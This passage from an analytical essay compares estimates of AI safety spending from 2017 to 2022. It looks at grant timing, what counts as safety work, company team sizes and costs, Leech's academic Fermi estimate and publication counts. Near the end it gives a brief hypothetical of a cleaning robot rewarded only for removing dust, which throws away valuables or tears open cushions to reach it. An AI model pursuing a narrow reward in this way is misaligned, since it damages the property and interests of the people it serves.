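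Tax returns offer another check, because most US nonprofits have to publish their annual expenses. Income is less useful, since US accounting rules generally require a charity to record an unconditional multi-year pledge as income when the donor makes it, which creates the same problem as using award dates. University centres such as CSET don't file separate returns, and British organisations don't file US returns unless they have an American arm.

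OpenAI's returns are also hard to interpret for 2019. Granted AI's *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants*, an article from a company that helps people apply for grants, reports that the OpenAI nonprofit's annual expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. OpenAI had set up a for-profit company and shifted its focus there. Spreading the Open Philanthropy grant evenly assigns $10 million to 2019, about three times the nonprofit's total expenses that year. The company may have used the money, or the nonprofit may have spent it earlier, but the nonprofit's total expenses don't show which.

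### What would settle the matter

The easiest improvement would be to publish each grant's term alongside its amount. Open Philanthropy's database has columns for the amount and date but none for the term, so spreading the awards over their terms means looking up each grant individually. By contrast, the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists a 24-month term for a $2 million grant, awarded in November 2019, for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity.

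A proper count of spending would also need payment dates and a yearly statement from each recipient of how much it had spent and how much remained. University centres would have to publish their own accounts, and funders would have to label money meant for regranting. For 2017 to 2019, though, the accounts of OpenAI and CSET alone would probably resolve most of the uncertainty about timing, because those two organisations received so much of the money.

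## Second source of disagreement: which work and which payers count

The five estimates would still disagree even if every funder published its payment dates, because they cover different work and different payers. In the table below, "unclear" means the estimator didn't explain what the figure covers.

| Estimate | Company teams | University research without effective altruism money | AI policy | Training and outreach |
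|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar, 2017 | Yes | Only if aimed at existential risk | Long-term strategy only | Outreach yes, rationality training only in the higher total |
| Todd, 2019 | No | No | Yes | Partly, since movement building has its own line |
| Ord, 2020 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hilton, 2020 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, probably yes | Unclear |
| McAleese, to 2024 | No, estimated separately | Mostly no, estimated separately | Yes | Partly, depending on the funder's categories |

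Only the two estimates for 2020 have unclear cells. Hilton's head count includes people who work on strategy and advocacy, so his $50 million estimate probably includes spending on that work.

Todd's figure depends heavily on whether AI policy work counts as AI safety. Open Philanthropy counts a grant as AI governance work if that was at least part of the grant's purpose, and its examples include scholarships, career advice and training for government officials. Not everyone would call this AI safety. McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, counted 10 researchers at CSET, and a reader objected that the centre wasn't focused on AI safety and had far fewer than 10 people who were. McAleese, who had found more than 20 CSET publications from that year, about half of them on AI governance, kept the 10. The CSET grant supplies about $18 million of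 Todd's $40 million for 2019, so excluding it would cut the figure to about $22 million.

### What a company safety team costs

Farquhar assumed that every company researcher cost $300,000 a year. McAleese's model, which describes about 2023, instead multiplies the estimated size of each company's safety team by the median salary, and then by about two to cover other costs. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions add about 30% to the cost of a salary, and offices, travel and computing add more. McAleese based the multiplier on the tax returns of two nonprofits. MIRI's total expenses were 1.6 times its wages, and Redwood Research's were 3.3 times.

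| Company | Safety team | Median salary | Cost per person | Cost of team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5 to 20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6 million to $15 million |
| OpenAI | 5 to 20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9 million to $20 million |
| Anthropic | 10 to 40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2 million to $32 million |
| Conjecture, a start-up founded in 2022 | 5 to 15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2 million to $5.5 million |

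The model gives a combined total of $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. A simpler calculation from the middle of each team's range gives 60 people at an average of about $508,000, or $30.5 million. The Anthropic row doesn't quite follow McAleese's rule, which would double $360,000 to $720,000. Correcting it would add about $3 million.

At Farquhar's figure of $300,000 each, the same 60 people would have cost $18 million. OpenAI's tax filings suggest that $300,000 was already low in 2017, and pay at AI companies had probably risen by 2022. McAleese's cost figures are therefore the better choice for 2022, though they may be too high for the earlier years.

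The multiplier is the weakest part of the model. The 60 people's salaries come to $16.6 million, so the total would be $27 million using MIRI's ratio and $55 million using Redwood's. Much of MIRI's work was mathematical, while Redwood ran experiments on AI models, which need more computing. Company teams are more like Redwood in this respect. McAleese thought his total was probably too low, because a company like OpenAI must spend far more on computing than a nonprofit.

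Computing for safety experiments belongs in the total, since the research can't happen without it. The cost of training the model that the researchers study is harder to justify including, because the company would usually have trained it anyway. But someone who believes that safety researchers need their own frontier models could count much of Anthropic's budget, which would far outweigh the rest of the table.

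Some research serves both safety and commercial purposes. McAleese credits OpenAI with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He counts this as a contribution to safety, but it also made language models much easier to sell. None of the estimates has a rule for dividing the cost of such work between the two purposes.

### How large the teams were from 2017 to 2022

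Records of company teams before 2023 are patchy. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI at the time, gave some of the best figures in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022). He is not the Hilton who wrote for 80,000 Hours. In a note added in March 2026, he warned that much of the post no longer applied, but its staff numbers are still useful for the earlier period.

| Date | Company | People working on safety | Who counted |
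|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | DeepMind | 3 to 4 | Farquhar |
| End of 2016 | OpenAI and Google Brain | 0.5 to 1.5 each | Farquhar |
| End of 2020 | OpenAI | 7 on the main alignment team, excluding interpretability | Jacob Hilton |
| August 2022 | OpenAI | 30 on alignment and 15 on policy | Jacob Hilton |
| September 2022 | DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture | 20, 20, 15 and 10 on technical work | McAleese |
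| 2022 | DeepMind | 20 to 25, excluding strategy and governance | A member of the team |

The four-year gap after 2016 includes the year of Todd's estimate. If the teams at DeepMind and OpenAI grew steadily between the dates in the table, they had about 17 people in mid-2019. Those people would have cost $5 million at Farquhar's rate and just under $8 million at McAleese's. Including company teams would raise Todd's estimate from $40 million to roughly $45 million to $48 million.

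For 2022, multiplying McAleese's head count by his later costs per person gives $32 million for the four companies, the same as his model for 2023. But he counted 20 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, while Jacob Hilton, who worked there, counted 30. Using Hilton's count raises the total to $38 million.

A stricter definition has a larger effect. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from March 2023, puts OpenAI's "scalable alignment" team at about seven people, who were looking for ways to supervise AI systems too capable for people to check directly. Jacob Hilton's count of 30 also included people trying to make OpenAI's existing products behave as intended. Both counts could be right. At $600,000 a person, the smaller team cost about $4 million a year and the larger group $18 million.

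### Leech's estimate for universities

Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that academics outside the effective altruism movement contributed about as much to AI safety as the movement did, or more. He made a rough calculation by multiplying several guessed quantities, a method called a Fermi estimate. He counted only technical AI research at universities and left out the best-known safety centres, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, because he treated them as part of the movement.

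Leech started with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. He then estimated how much of their work was relevant:

*SR* = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*)

Here *SR* is the relevant share, *C* is the share of AI work that improves capabilities, and *S* is the share that makes today's systems safer. *CS* is the part of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety. *SL* is the part of short-term safety work that also helps control much more advanced AI. Leech assumed that this work was 80% less useful than work aimed directly at advanced AI.

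Leech told readers to replace his inputs with their own. If *C* is 90%, *S* is 2%, *CS* is 5% and *SL* is 10%, the relevant share is 0.65%, or about 610 people in the middle of his range. After the 80% discount, they count as about 120 researchers working directly on the problem. The movement had roughly 100 at the time. He found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for this research, since late 2018, and about 110 researchers in a review of work from 2019.

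Academia can therefore match the movement even if more than 99% of its AI research is irrelevant. But the result changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Change to the example | Equivalent full-time researchers |
|---|---|
| None | 122 |
| Field of 15,920 people | 21 |
| Capabilities work never helps with safety (*CS* = 0) | 37 |
| Only 1% of short-term safety work carries over (*SL* = 1%) | 12 |
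| Discount of 98% | 12 |
| Discount of 10% | 547 |

The smaller estimate of the field's size is the number of people who submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2019, as reported in *Unintentional AI safety research*. That is surely too low for the whole field, since many academics publish elsewhere. Leech's figure looks more plausible given the roughly 250,000 AI papers a year that the publication data discussed below imply.

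The discounts of 10% and 98% come from a comment by Vojta Kovařík on Leech's post. He was unsure how much less useful a person's work becomes if they don't know about the risk, and thought either extreme was possible. Another commenter guessed that the movement did about 70% of the useful work, which in the example would require a discount of about 93%. The same person noted that Leech had found nine useful academic ideas from two decades, but thought two from the movement in 2019 alone were more important. Leech replied that the nine were just the ones he had come across by chance. He later concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

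Hilton tested the method by adapting Leech's figures to his own, stricter definition. He got an average of 580 full-time technical researchers, with a 90% interval of 125 to 1,848. His two counts of staff at known organisations, each using a different method, had given 196 and 267. The geometric mean of the three figures, which he used as his combined estimate, is about 310. Without the Leech-based figure, the mean would have been about 230, so including more of academia raised the technical head count by roughly a third.

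### From researchers to dollars

McAleese's best guess for universities is $1 million a year. His lower bound of $220,000 covers only academics connected to effective altruism, and his upper bound of $64 million also covers others. He chose a figure near the lower bound because he was counting only actual AI safety research that the movement's funders hadn't paid for. Most of the academic groups he knew about received money from those funders.

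Open Philanthropy's 2019 fellowships cost about $58,000 per doctoral student per year, so $1 million would support about 17 students, which seems low for the whole world. McAleese found more than 200 researchers who listed "AI Safety" as an interest on Google Scholar, although many worked at companies or nonprofits. If 50 were academics whom governments or universities paid $58,000 a year, they would have cost about $3 million annually. The narrow total for universities was therefore probably a few million dollars at most.

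Leech was measuring useful effort rather than money. At $100,000 each, the 610 relevant academics in the example would cost $61 million, which is close to McAleese's upper bound. Applying the 80% discount would reduce this to $12 million, but the discount doesn't belong in an estimate of spending. A university that pays a researcher $100,000 has spent $100,000 even if only a fifth of the work helps. The $12 million is the value of the work relative to research aimed directly at the problem, so it shouldn't be counted alongside grants and salaries.

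### Counting papers

Another way to measure university research is to count publications. *The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, found about 30,000 articles related to AI safety from 2017 to 2022. The yearly number grew by 315%, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research, because the rest of the field was growing too.

ETO trained a machine-learning model to find relevant articles in a large collection of academic papers. ETO counted only articles with English titles or abstracts and couldn't count research that companies kept private. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an update, found about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023. In it, ETO explains that it used "a very broad definition" and that the model sometimes picks out the wrong papers. The topics include algorithmic fairness and gender bias, which the estimates of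 AI safety spending leave out. They also include data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, and methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

The American figures suggest that the results depend on the method. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that 5% of AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021 were about safety, compared with 1% for China. ETO's first analysis implies about 12,000 American safety papers for 2017 to 2022, and the update implies about 13,500 for 2018 to 2023. But ETO's *AI safety* page lists only 11,829 for 2019 to 2024, even though it shows American output growing by 66% over those years. ETO has probably changed how it identifies safety papers or assigns them to countries.

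Counting papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, gives much smaller numbers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used an automated classifier and found nine safety papers in 2019 and 48 in 2022, or 1% of the papers accepted that year. Interpretability, the study of how a model produces its outputs, was the largest topic across all the years covered.

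For 2019, there were nine safety papers at these conferences and about 50 substantial pieces of work in the review that Leech used. If ETO's yearly count grew at a steady rate, its total for that year was about 3,900. Conference counts miss some of the most relevant work, because about half of the safety researchers in a 2022 survey regarded the Alignment Forum as their main place to publish. ETO's count, by contrast, includes thousands of papers that none of the five estimators would have recognised as AI safety.

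### Whether motive should matter

People who prefer the narrow definition think that research aimed at the worst outcomes is more likely to prevent them. One of Leech's critics argued that the hardest problems probably need "really focused attention" and that people working on something else would rarely solve them. Another commenter, who was deploying AI systems in hospitals, estimated that more than 90% of research on explaining AI decisions did little to show how the models worked. Much of it was meant to make users trust a system, whether or not they should. A third commenter thought that mainstream AI research usually helped capabilities at least as much as safety.

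There is also a practical argument for leaving out indirect work. Todd replied to Leech that most problems benefit from it. Biomedical research, for example, helps with ageing even when that isn't its purpose. Counting mainstream computer science towards AI safety, but not biomedical research towards ageing, would make AI safety look less neglected only because the two fields were counted differently.

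The case for a broad definition is strongest where the same technical problem appears in both fields. Fixing a system that fails when its input is slightly noisy makes it more useful and safer, whoever does the work. Leech noted that transparency, which lets people see a system's goals and inner workings, was central to six of 11 proposals for controlling advanced AI. He also listed useful ideas from universities, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from how they behave.

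Companies can have commercial reasons to solve the same problems. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom Leech quotes, gives the example of a cleaning robot rewarded only for removing dust. It might throw away valuable objects or tear open a sofa cushion to reach the dust inside. No one would want to buy it until someone found a better way to give it goals, and that work could also help with more dangerous systems.

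Motive is hard to check in any case. Jacob Hilton's impression was that only a minority of OpenAI's staff had joined mainly to reduce existential risk from AI, although this was a more common reason among people hired for safety work. A strict test of motive could therefore exclude part of the company's alignment team. McAleese faced a similar problem in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. An academic complained that McAleese had counted people at organisations with an AI safety label and missed researchers who did the same work without it, and McAleese agreed. A member of one Cambridge centre thought McAleese had also overcounted, since perhaps only a quarter of the centre's 25 people belonged in the total.

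The narrow definition is still better for estimating spending, as long as it depends on a project's goal and not on why each employee took the job. Under a broader definition, it would be hard to decide how much of some government budgets to count. In 2022 the UK's main research funder announced £117 million, or about $150 million, for doctoral training in AI, with "responsible and trustworthy AI" as one of several priorities. Counting just a tenth of that as AI safety would add $15 million, and there's no obvious reason to choose a tenth.

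Someone choosing what to research should look at the broader field, broken down by topic. If two methods could do the same job, it may not matter that one has little funding. But if advanced AI needs to be both robust and aligned with people's goals, another thousand papers on robustness won't make up for too little work on alignment. Even Leech doubted that his higher total should change how much priority AI safety gets, because safety spending was still tiny compared with spending on capabilities and small for the field's importance.

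### The same year under three definitions

The calculation below shows how much the definition matters for 2022, the year with the best records of company teams. It uses staff numbers instead of grants so that the timing of awards doesn't affect it.

The narrow definition covers only technical research aimed at preventing catastrophe. The middle one adds AI policy, training, outreach and all of OpenAI's alignment researchers. The broad one adds other safety research at universities and companies, whatever its motive. The assumptions are:

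- **Outside the companies:** McAleese's 2022 count gives 212 technical and 66 non-technical researchers, here assumed to cost $200,000 each, including support staff and computing.
- **Company alignment teams:** These use McAleese's 2022 head counts and his later costs per person. For OpenAI, the narrow definition uses the seven people on scalable alignment, and the others use Jacob Hilton's 30.
- **Company policy staff:** OpenAI had 15 and DeepMind had 10.
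- **Training and outreach:** $5 million, which is a guess.
- **Other university research:** This is 2% of the middle of Leech's range for academics, or 1,870 people, at $100,000 each.
- **Other company research:** Leech reports that companies publish about a tenth as many AI papers as universities. A tenth of 1,870 is 187 people, or 112 after removing the 75 already counted, at $500,000 each.

| Millions of dollars in 2022 | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
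|---|---|---|---|
| Company alignment teams | 24 | 38 | 38 |
| Other technical AI safety researchers | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Policy and strategy | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| Training and outreach | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Other safety research at universities | 0 | 0 | 187 |
| Other safety research at companies | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| Total | 66 | 111 | 354 |

The broad total is more than five times the narrow one. Most of the difference comes from university research, which is the least certain entry. It is based on the assumption that 2% of papers means 2% of researchers' time, and it includes a few dozen academics whom McAleese had already counted. Removing them would lower the total by only a few million dollars, but raising the cost per academic from $100,000 to $150,000 would increase the total by more than $90 million.

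The middle definition is closest to what McAleese was trying to measure. His total is $150 million ($117 million of grants, $32 million for companies and $1 million for universities), about a third more than the $111 million here. Some of the grants probably paid for work after 2022. The assumed $200,000 per researcher could also be too low, and every extra $50,000 would add about $14 million.

Applying Leech's 80% discount to the last two rows would reduce the broad total from $354 million to about $160 million, but the result would measure value rather than spending.
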